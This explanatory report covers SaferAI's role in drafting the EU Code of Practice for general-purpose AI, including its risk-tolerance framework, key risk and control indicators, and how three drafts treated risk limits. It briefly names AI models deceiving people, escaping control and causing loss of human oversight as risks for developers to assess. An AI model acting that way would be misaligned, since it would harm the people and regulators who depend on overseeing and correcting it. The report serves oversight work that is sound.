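# SaferAI and the risk management rules in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

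## SaferAI and how the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025 for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. SaferAI, a small French nonprofit, took part in the drafting. It wanted AI developers to manage risk as the aviation and nuclear industries do, starting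 with a stated limit on how much risk they accept.

### The organisation

Siméon Campos started SaferAI in 2023, after co-founding EffiSciences, an organisation that runs training courses in responsible AI. He was executive director throughout the drafting of the Code. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), he described SaferAI as an organisation focused on risk management that advises governments, AI safety institutes and companies. The OECD's profile *Siméon Campos* now lists him as founder and board member. Henry Papadatos, who was already managing director during the drafting, leads the organisation. Before joining, he did technical research on language models at the University of California, Berkeley.

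The other senior staff had mostly built their careers outside AI. According to a profile on Manifund, a site where grantmakers explain their funding decisions, head of research Malcolm Murray had been a managing vice president at the consultancy Gartner, and head of policy Chloe Touzet had been a researcher at the OECD. Cornelia Kutterer, once Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, was an adviser. Adam Gleave, the grantmaker who wrote the assessment, thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on risk management and standards, but worried that its inexperienced leadership had taken on too many projects at once. SaferAI told Manifund that its money came from several institutional and private funders in the AI safety field, and that it could not publish the full list.

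One of those projects is technical standards, run by James Gealy, an engineer who spent fifteen years in the space industry. According to the AI Standards Hub's page *James Gealy*, he co-leads the project for a European standard on AI risk management at CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies. He also edits an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) for large language models. Campos has also served as a technical expert at European and international standards bodies.

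SaferAI is better known for rating AI companies on their safety frameworks. In 2024 these were documents in which a developer set out how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models, usually by naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it would apply if a model acquired them. Companies wrote them voluntarily, many after a summit in Seoul that May, and chose which risks to cover and how firmly to commit.

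SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024. Campos told Chow in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that their purpose was to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. A second round appeared on 17 July 2025, a week after the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method, which scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%.

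These scores are low, but the scale is demanding, and SaferAI built it. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, so a score measures how far a company's written commitments are from SaferAI's ideal. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure what the company does in practice. According to Campos, SaferAI has also co-written such a framework, for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

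### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to businesses and users further down the value chain.

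Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Campos put that at roughly the scale of GPT-4, and noted that chairs of the drafting groups had publicly suggested raising the threshold tenfold, which would leave the AI Office with far fewer models to supervise. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the Commission can amend the threshold as the technology develops, and that a provider whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

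Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four further duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also give the model adequate cybersecurity protection. The article does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk or a method for determining one.

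For most products, EU law leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write on a mandate from the Commission. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli explains that this was not feasible for general-purpose AI. AI safety was a young field, few companies had the expertise, and the rules had to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, much sooner than a standards committee could finish. Legislators therefore added Article 56, under which companies, independent experts and civil society draw up a code of practice together. Caroli expected the Code to serve only until standards exist.

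Article 56, as reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also requires a code to cover the type, nature and sources of systemic risks and the measures for assessing and managing them. Those measures must be proportionate to the risks and "take into consideration their severity and probability". SaferAI wanted companies to state their limits in terms of probability and severity, so the idea had some basis in the law before the drafting began.

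### What signing the Code does

Two days after the Code came out, Papadatos wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies following it gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the law. That overstates the legal position. Only harmonised standards can confer such a presumption, as Caroli pointed out for CSIS, although she expected the Code to have similar effects in practice. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still fallen short of Article 55.

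The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so providers that sign it may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's guidance on signing, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter, and any signatory may withdraw at any time.

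The Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, as the European Commission repeatedly says in its questions and answers. This limited what SaferAI could achieve, because the drafters could not ask for anything beyond the Act. But any SaferAI demand that made it into the text would give companies an accepted way to comply with a binding law, which no earlier safety framework had done.

### The drafting

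The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. According to Caroli, it had first leaned towards working behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, which formed the basis of the first draft. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, 2024). According to CSIS, more than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, while industry made up 21% and model providers 4%.

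Participants chose among four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three produced what became the Safety and Security chapter: one worked on identifying and assessing systemic risk, one on technical measures to reduce it, and one on companies' internal risk management and governance. The AI Office selected each group's chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and the participants commented on them.

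Nine of the thirteen experts were responsible for the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria, chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chaired the group on technical mitigation with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the governance group with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. Bengio had previously supported SaferAI's company ratings, according to the OECD's profile *Henry Papadatos*, but this is at most evidence that he and SaferAI shared an outlook.

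In every round, the chairs published a draft, presented it to the working groups, took questions and ran polls, and then collected written comments, usually over two to four weeks. They also met the member states' representatives and held separate workshops with the model providers before starting on the next draft.

| Version | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
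| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – |

The drafting fell behind schedule. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came more than three weeks late. The AI Office first planned to publish the final text in April 2025, then in May, but it appeared in July, a little over three weeks before the rules began to apply.

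The provider workshops gave the companies a channel that SaferAI did not have. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft to discuss. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), discussions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office circulated high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the frankest exchanges would happen in these workshops and that the other groups might matter less as a result. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned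 additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, but only for the last round.

Official figures for the number of participants differ. The Commission cited about 1,000 stakeholders from the kick-off through the third draft, and "over 1,000" when it published the final text. It gave a figure of more than 1,400 in its questions and answers, as did the AI Office in its farewell message to participants, which CEPIC, one of the participants, reposted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most likely, the lower figure comes from attendance at the kick-off and the higher one is a running total for the whole process. Participants submitted more than 1,600 written responses over the three rounds, including 354 on the first draft.

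### SaferAI's part in it

SaferAI was one of the participants. Murray was a member of a working group and contributed on risk governance. Papadatos gave feedback in the public process, as disclosed in a note at the end of his AI Frontiers article. The Manifund profile lists "involvement in the EU AI Act Code of Practice" among SaferAI's policy work, alongside an American consortium on AI safety and a G7 task force, but does not describe that involvement.

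None of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter came from SaferAI, and Campos did not present the text as his organisation's work. In his August 2025 talk he called the drafting a highly expert-driven process, named the research organisations METR and RAND among the participants, and credited the chairs with running it. He said he was surprised by parts of the result, particularly how much the Code required of companies' internal governance. He drew only one connection to SaferAI's own work, saying that the Code had "largely improved upon" the risk management framework SaferAI published during the drafting.

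## What SaferAI wanted: a stated limit on risk

SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) in February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code. SaferAI wrote it for AI developers rather than for the drafters, but it is the fullest statement of what the organisation wanted. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues complained that companies' safety frameworks hardly drew on the risk management literature. They were most worried that no company had a well-defined risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits in advance not to exceed. Without one, they argued, risk can keep rising as models improve while the safeguards become less adequate.

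### The aviation comparison

SaferAI's favourite example of such a limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires that failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event per 114,155 aircraft-years, and Papadatos repeated the figure in AI Frontiers. A billion hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is about 114,155, so an aircraft-year here means a year of flying without ever landing. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year would need about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours.

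Both texts also present the figure as a limit on catastrophic accidents, which is too broad, because the FAA document they rely on concerns the design of aircraft systems. A later SaferAI paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), applies the figure more exactly, to "failure conditions". Accidents also have other causes, so the figure is not the risk that a passenger runs. In his August 2025 talk, Campos said that aviation had learnt from its incident reports that people, more than machines, were behind most failures. SaferAI wanted to borrow the practice behind the figure, in which a public authority sets a number and manufacturers have to design to it.

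### The four parts of the framework

The first part, risk identification, starts with the risks researchers have already described. A developer may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must document why. The developer and outside testers then look for risks nobody has described, by red-teaming the model without a fixed list of topics. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might use knowledge from a user's files to help them make a biological weapon, even if its training data contained nothing dangerous. Finally, for each serious risk, the developer sets out step by step how the model could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this kind of risk modelling with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault forwards, and fault trees, which trace an accident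 back to its possible causes.

The second part, risk analysis and evaluation, covers the risk tolerance and the thresholds that follow from it. The third, risk treatment, covers safeguards that keep the model from being stolen or escaping control, and safeguards that limit what users can do with it. For models so capable that tests can no longer rule out serious harm, Campos and colleagues also wanted positive evidence of safety, for example from examining a model's internal workings. They acknowledged that in early 2025 no method could give strong guarantees of this kind, so they asked developers for a credible plan to develop one.

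The last part, governance, comes largely from banking and other regulated industries. Each risk has one named manager responsible for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but doesn't make decisions about risk. The board oversees the managers and the risk officer, and auditors check whether the system works.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company close to a release date faces commercial pressure to cut corners. Developers can use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and computing power, to forecast which thresholds a new model will cross.

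### From a tolerance to measurable thresholds

A risk tolerance should preferably combine probability, severity and time, for example less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead give the probability of a scenario described in words. One example in the framework is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

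Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so the developer has to translate it into things that can be measured. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times per month that users get round a model's restrictions. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, and if the model reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second.

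The risk model connects the pair to the tolerance. Experts estimate the probability of each step in a scenario and how much an AI model with a given ability would change it. For example, they might work out which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test made up of such tasks would correspond to estimated changes in real-world risk, unlike scores on ordinary benchmarks.

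Setting any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. A developer that cannot meet the required KCI threshold must pause development. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to adjust the model's capabilities. A strict tolerance would then cap how capable a model may become.

They give one fictional example with numbers. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain "security level 3". Campos explained in his talk that this means protection against theft by anyone short of a state, including insiders. The wording of the tolerance is garbled, but the intended limit is evidently a less than 1% chance per year that the model causes more than $500 million in damage.

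The example omits the calculation, so the table shows one with invented probabilities for a single scenario, in which criminals steal the model and use it in an attack.

| Model and security | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that the thieves then cause over $500 million in damage | Overall chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on Cybench, basic security | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 60% on Cybench, security level 3 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
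| More capable model, security level 3 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |

The first model exceeds the 1% limit with basic security but falls under it with security level 3. The model in the third row has the same security but exceeds the limit because it is more useful to thieves. A real calculation would also have to include other scenarios, such as criminals misusing the model through the ordinary product. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among the capabilities it wants to build.

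### What a capability threshold leaves out

Company frameworks already had if-then rules of this kind, but they started from a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), for example, requires a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy describes these safeguards as reducing risk to "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for an acceptable level and no probability of such an attack with or without the safeguards.

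Murray and colleagues object that a company in this position measures a source of risk and not the risk itself, so it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are sufficient. It may also miss abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Campos also complained that companies other than Meta almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, so outsiders had no basis for judging whether a threshold was in the right place.

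SaferAI had already criticised Anthropic over measurability in October 2024, shortly before the first draft of the Code, when the company issued this version of its policy. Papadatos called it a step backwards. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the ASL-3 level if it succeeded on 50% of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. The new version instead referred to a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. It also set objectives for safeguards where the old one had listed measures. In his view, Anthropic was asking the public for trust while leaving itself room to change its standards later. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

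His comparison was not quite like for like, because the policy's changelog lists the threshold for AI research as an addition. Anthropic had replaced the self-replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint triggers further evaluation, whereas reaching the old threshold automatically triggered stricter safeguards. The old tests were also less firm than Papadatos implied, since Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls some of them "placeholder evaluations".

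The changelog does support his main point. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue, with evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are reasonable grounds for updating tests, but they do not address the worry that a company can more easily conclude that a model passes if it chooses its evidence after seeing the model.

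In SaferAI's terms, Anthropic had given up a KRI threshold. Like the other companies, it had no risk tolerance. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The version in force since July 2026 has sections on a safety roadmap and on "Risk Reports" with external review.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

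SaferAI's approach depends on estimates of how likely a harm is, and many of these harms have never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They were writing about existential risk, and they doubt forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that are not purely physical. Aviation regulators can compare a predicted failure rate with the record of many flights, but no such record exists for an AI-assisted pandemic. A company that disliked a limit could therefore look for an expert who gave a lower estimate.

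SaferAI concedes much of this. Campos and colleagues wrote that existing methods could not rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below a tolerance. They defend their approach partly by arguing that a developer who releases a model with certain safeguards has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it gives a number, and that leaving the level unstated only hides it from everyone else. Murray and colleagues add that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong. For example, a forecast that AI will increase damage from cybercrime tenfold can be tested, while almost any outcome fits a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime.

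An estimate can also be a range. In his talk, Campos suggested intervals or orders of magnitude, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. SaferAI produces such ranges using the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce.

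In December 2025 SaferAI tried this out on cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

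An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each one. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time works in 33% of cases, but at 90% per step it works in 59%.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular tasks from Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. A computer drew random values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total. With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine risk models, most of all for phishing.

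The method produces numbers, but they are fragile. Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Where they could compare the two, the simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities but gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A limit of 1% means little if the choice of panel can change the result that much, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

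The study also falls short of SaferAI's own framework in two ways. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so it connects KRIs to harm but does not test the role of KCIs. It also estimates average yearly damage, while the limit in the fictional example is on the chance of damage exceeding $500 million. That chance can depend mostly on rare disasters, which the researchers say their method captures poorly.

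Cybercrime is also the easier case, since insurers, police and security firms have recorded many attacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as stand-ins for experts, still describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as "emerging" and names cyber offence as one of its most developed areas. So for now the objection holds against using these estimates as a legal limit. It is much weaker against requiring companies to produce them, because a regulator can learn from a rough estimate and the reasoning behind it even when the number is too uncertain to enforce.

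### Who should set the limit

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, each developer should set and document its own, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. The framework's own example, a 10% chance per year of damage to critical infrastructure, would need extensive justification by that standard.

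The interim arrangement gives a company reason to choose a high limit, because the company profits from releasing a model while other people bear most of the harm. Publishing the limit would at least let others object to it. A second weakness is that each developer controls only the risk from its own systems, while Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If ten developers each kept to a 1% yearly limit, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused the harm in a given year could reach about 9.6%. Someone with a view of the whole industry would have to divide the total among them.

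In July 2025, Papadatos still thought regulators should work towards explicit limits, but he accepted in AI Frontiers that these were hard to define for every risk while the field was so young. Campos blamed the slow progress partly on companies not sharing any estimates they made. SaferAI's immediate demand was therefore that developers state their own limit and estimate their risk against it, which was more modest than asking for an FAA-style limit for AI.

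## Three drafts, November 2024 to March 2025

Under all three drafts of the Code, each company would set its own limit on risk. The chairs kept changing how precisely a company had to define that limit, what it had to do when a model reached it, and which risks it had to cover. Some critics found the rules too prescriptive, and others thought they covered the wrong risks.

### The first draft

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs set out a structure and left many details open. Each company would write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it managed systemic risk. It would sort dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies (such as deceiving people) and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The company would match safeguards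 to the tiers to keep risk below that level.

The chairs left the tiers undefined and asked participants whether a standard was emerging and whether the word "severity" was confusing, since risk normally combines severity with probability. They had reason to ask because SaferAI's objection to the companies' capability thresholds also applied to these tiers.

The draft had stricter requirements for risk analysis. A company had to identify the pathways by which its model could cause harm and estimate the probability of harm through each. It also had to choose "systemic risk indicators" for the dangerous capabilities involved and forecast when a future model would trigger them. These indicators resembled SaferAI's KRIs, but the chairs did not require them to be numerical.

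Each company would state in advance when insufficient safeguards would lead it to stop developing a model, withdraw it or delete it, and how it could resume, for example by improving the safeguards or by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The cost-benefit route could have made the limit meaningless, because a company might call a level of risk intolerable in its framework and then, with a finished model that reached that level, argue that the benefits justified releasing it. The only protection was that the company had to include the analysis in its safety report on the model and make it more rigorous for graver risks.

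The rules on internal governance were brief. An executive had to be responsible for systemic risk, and the board had to oversee it, for instance through a risk committee. Once a year, the company would assess whether it had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, and present the results to the board.

SaferAI does not appear to have published a separate analysis of this draft or the second. The AI Office collected comments through a confidential survey, so outsiders can read only the responses that participants released themselves, such as the one from ACT (2024), an association of app developers. The survey form is available as COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

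### The second draft and its performance indicators

Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the tiers of severity with "risk tiers". For every systemic risk it identified, a company had to define a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable and justify its choice. It could define tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use. Where possible, the tiers had to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies also had to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to SaferAI's wish that a public authority should set the limit, although that would have happened only if the AI Office had issued such guidance.

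ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a large association of computer scientists, wanted the chairs to go further and define the tiers by both the likelihood and the severity of a risk. It argued that this was normal practice in operational and cyber risk management. SaferAI made much the same argument in its framework in February 2025.

The chairs now named risk modelling as a suitable method for finding pathways to harm, but they no longer asked for the probability of each pathway. A company had to estimate the level of each risk, in numbers or in words as appropriate. Its report on each model also had to compare the risk with and without safeguards. SaferAI had found this comparison missing from the companies' frameworks.

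The cost-benefit route disappeared. A company that had decided to stop could resume only after adding safeguards and showing that the risk was below the unacceptable level. It could still mention benefits when justifying a release. The chairs also made clear that a company did not need anyone's permission to proceed. It only had to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, had a say in the decision.

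The main new element was a set of example key performance indicators (KPIs), most with numerical targets. These KPIs measure how thoroughly a company carries out the Code's procedures, whereas key risk indicators (KRIs) measure how dangerous a model is.

| What the company would measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier and an explanation of the choice | 100% |
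| Share of tests relevant to the highest risk tier that the company repeats every six months | 100% |
| Share of tests for the highest risk tier in a model's report that are state of the art | 80% |
| Average number of kinds of evidence not based on testing the model, for the highest risk tier | 2 |
| Share of licensees who report useful evidence about the highest risk tiers | 50% |

A company could have met several of these easily without making anyone safer. It could satisfy the first by setting its unacceptable tier so high that no model would reach it. It could improve its score on the third by omitting weaker tests from the report, even if they had found something worrying. The last depended largely on what other businesses chose to report.

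The governance indicators were more concrete. A large company would appoint a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk department, following the "Three Lines" model used by internal auditors. This model separates the people whose work creates risk from those who oversee it and those who independently check the whole system. Specific board members, such as those on a risk or audit committee, would need enough resources and information to supervise the company's risk management. Smaller companies could instead make one executive responsible. SaferAI proposed much the same structure in the framework it published two months later.

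The chairs had already dropped the first draft's rule that the safety report a company sent to the AI Office must be identical to the one it used for its own decisions. They dropped it because some respondents found it onerous and warned that it would distort internal decisions. For example, the chairs said, a legal department might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it.

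*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, raised broader objections. It called for substantial revisions, arguing that the draft went well beyond the Act and that the measures should be less prescriptive and focus on outcomes.

The complaint about scope is strongest against the governance indicators, because Article 55 does not mention how a company should organise itself. But recital 114, in the Act's preamble, gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how companies should manage systemic risk. The complaint is weaker against risk tiers, because Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, and a company cannot tell whether it has done enough without some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

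### The third draft

The chairs received 336 survey responses to the second draft. They removed all the KPIs from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and tightened the reporting duties instead. In their opening statement, they told participants not to expect any KPIs in the final text. They said many of the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the letter of a target but defeats its purpose.

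The chairs relaxed other rules too. Companies had to repeat their tests only when circumstances called for it, rather than every six months. The chairs kept the second draft's security goal, protection against theft by well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, but turned the specific security measures into examples. They also let a company reuse its risk analysis of one model for another derived from it, provided the new model was no more capable or dangerous. They feared that a broad definition of similar models would create "a big loop-hole", and asked participants for criticism.

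A company now needed "systemic risk acceptance criteria", meaning rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, for every risk it identified. But it had to define risk tiers only for a short list of selected risks. The chairs also removed the comparable scale, because it contradicted letting companies define tiers in different ways. Without it, the AI Office would find it harder to see that one company was tolerating more risk than another.

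In return, the tiers had to be measurable, and the company had to explain in detail how each one related to a harmful outcome, for example by describing a scenario. It also had to leave a safety margin for uncertainty about whether its safeguards would work. The list of ways to define a tier now included "quantitative estimates of risk", so a company could state its limit as a probability of harm, as SaferAI and the computer scientists wanted. It could also define a tier by a model's capability, without giving a probability.

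One of the chairs' examples was a tier for cyberattacks. A model would reach this tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation's, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before its model reached the tier, the company would need a level of security that the chairs noted did not yet exist. The example paired a sign of danger with a required safeguard, much as SaferAI pairs KRI and KCI thresholds. But it didn't include a test score that would show when a model had reached the tier, or an estimate of the harm that might follow. The chairs stressed that the example illustrated only the structure of a tier, not the right level of detail.

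The rules on estimation moved closer to SaferAI's position. A company had to describe at least one scenario for each selected risk, including the steps by which its model could cause the harm, and could use risk modelling to do so. It then had to estimate the risk, in numbers where possible and appropriate. For the risks on the short list, it had to make best efforts to use quantitative indicators that tracked a model's progress towards a tier. The chairs had brought these indicators back from the first draft to link the estimate to the decision on whether the risk was acceptable.

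They gave three examples of what an estimate might look like. One was a statement that a model "has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses", which has almost the same form as the risk tolerance in SaferAI's framework. The others were a collection of test results and a verbal description of what the model would enable someone to do. A company could therefore comply without estimating the probability of harm, as long as it could compare its results with its own criteria.

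The second draft required companies to forecast when their models would reach each risk tier, including tiers defined by outcomes such as widespread economic damage. Respondents objected that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities, so in the third draft the chairs required forecasts only for dangerous capabilities. The difficulty of predicting outcomes also affects SaferAI's method.

The third draft made the duty not to proceed more direct. The earlier drafts mainly required a company to write its own conditions for stopping into its framework. Under the third, it had to act whenever it judged a risk unacceptable. Before release, it could add safeguards until the risk was acceptable or keep the model off the market. After release, it had to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or "otherwise address" the risk. It then had to repeat the risk assessment before going ahead. The company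 still judged the risk by its own criteria, so it could make the duty easy to satisfy by setting a lenient limit.

The duty also applied during training. At milestones set in advance, such as every two- to fourfold increase in computing power, the company had to check whether the model might, before the next milestone, reach a tier for which the company lacked adequate safeguards. If so, it had to have the safeguards ready in time. SaferAI's framework included similar early preparation.

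On governance, companies committed to allocating responsibility for systemic risk at every level, providing enough resources, and promoting "a healthy risk culture". The commitment itself did not name a chief risk officer or any other post.

After these concessions, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the German lobby register, welcomed several improvements but still called parts of the draft "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". It warned that such provisions would use up companies' limited resources for risk management without clearly adding value.

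### What companies were already doing

Whether the third draft asked too much depends partly on how far it departed from existing practice. Lily Stelling, Campos and several co-authors examined this in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025). For each measure in the draft's 16 safety commitments, they looked for matching passages in companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany new models. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

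This weakens the claim that the draft as a whole was unrealistic. But a relevant passage may match only part of a measure, and a written policy does not prove that a company follows it. The study is also not a SaferAI position on the draft. It states that it does not assess legal compliance or take a view on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain.

In his August 2025 talk, Campos said that OpenAI described its thresholds in some detail and that Anthropic sometimes cited percentages from specific studies. But no company stated in advance, for all its risks, the test score at which it would stop. He thought fear of bad publicity kept companies from publishing any risk estimates they made. If he was right, companies had the least public experience with setting thresholds and estimating risks, the two practices that mattered most to SaferAI.

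### The dispute over which risks to include

The list of risks that every company had to address got shorter with each draft. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". In the third, they removed discrimination, leaving four.

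In its comments on the first draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the chairs to recognise large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The second draft included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but only on a secondary list of risks that companies had to consider. After the third draft, CAIDP complained that the text was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

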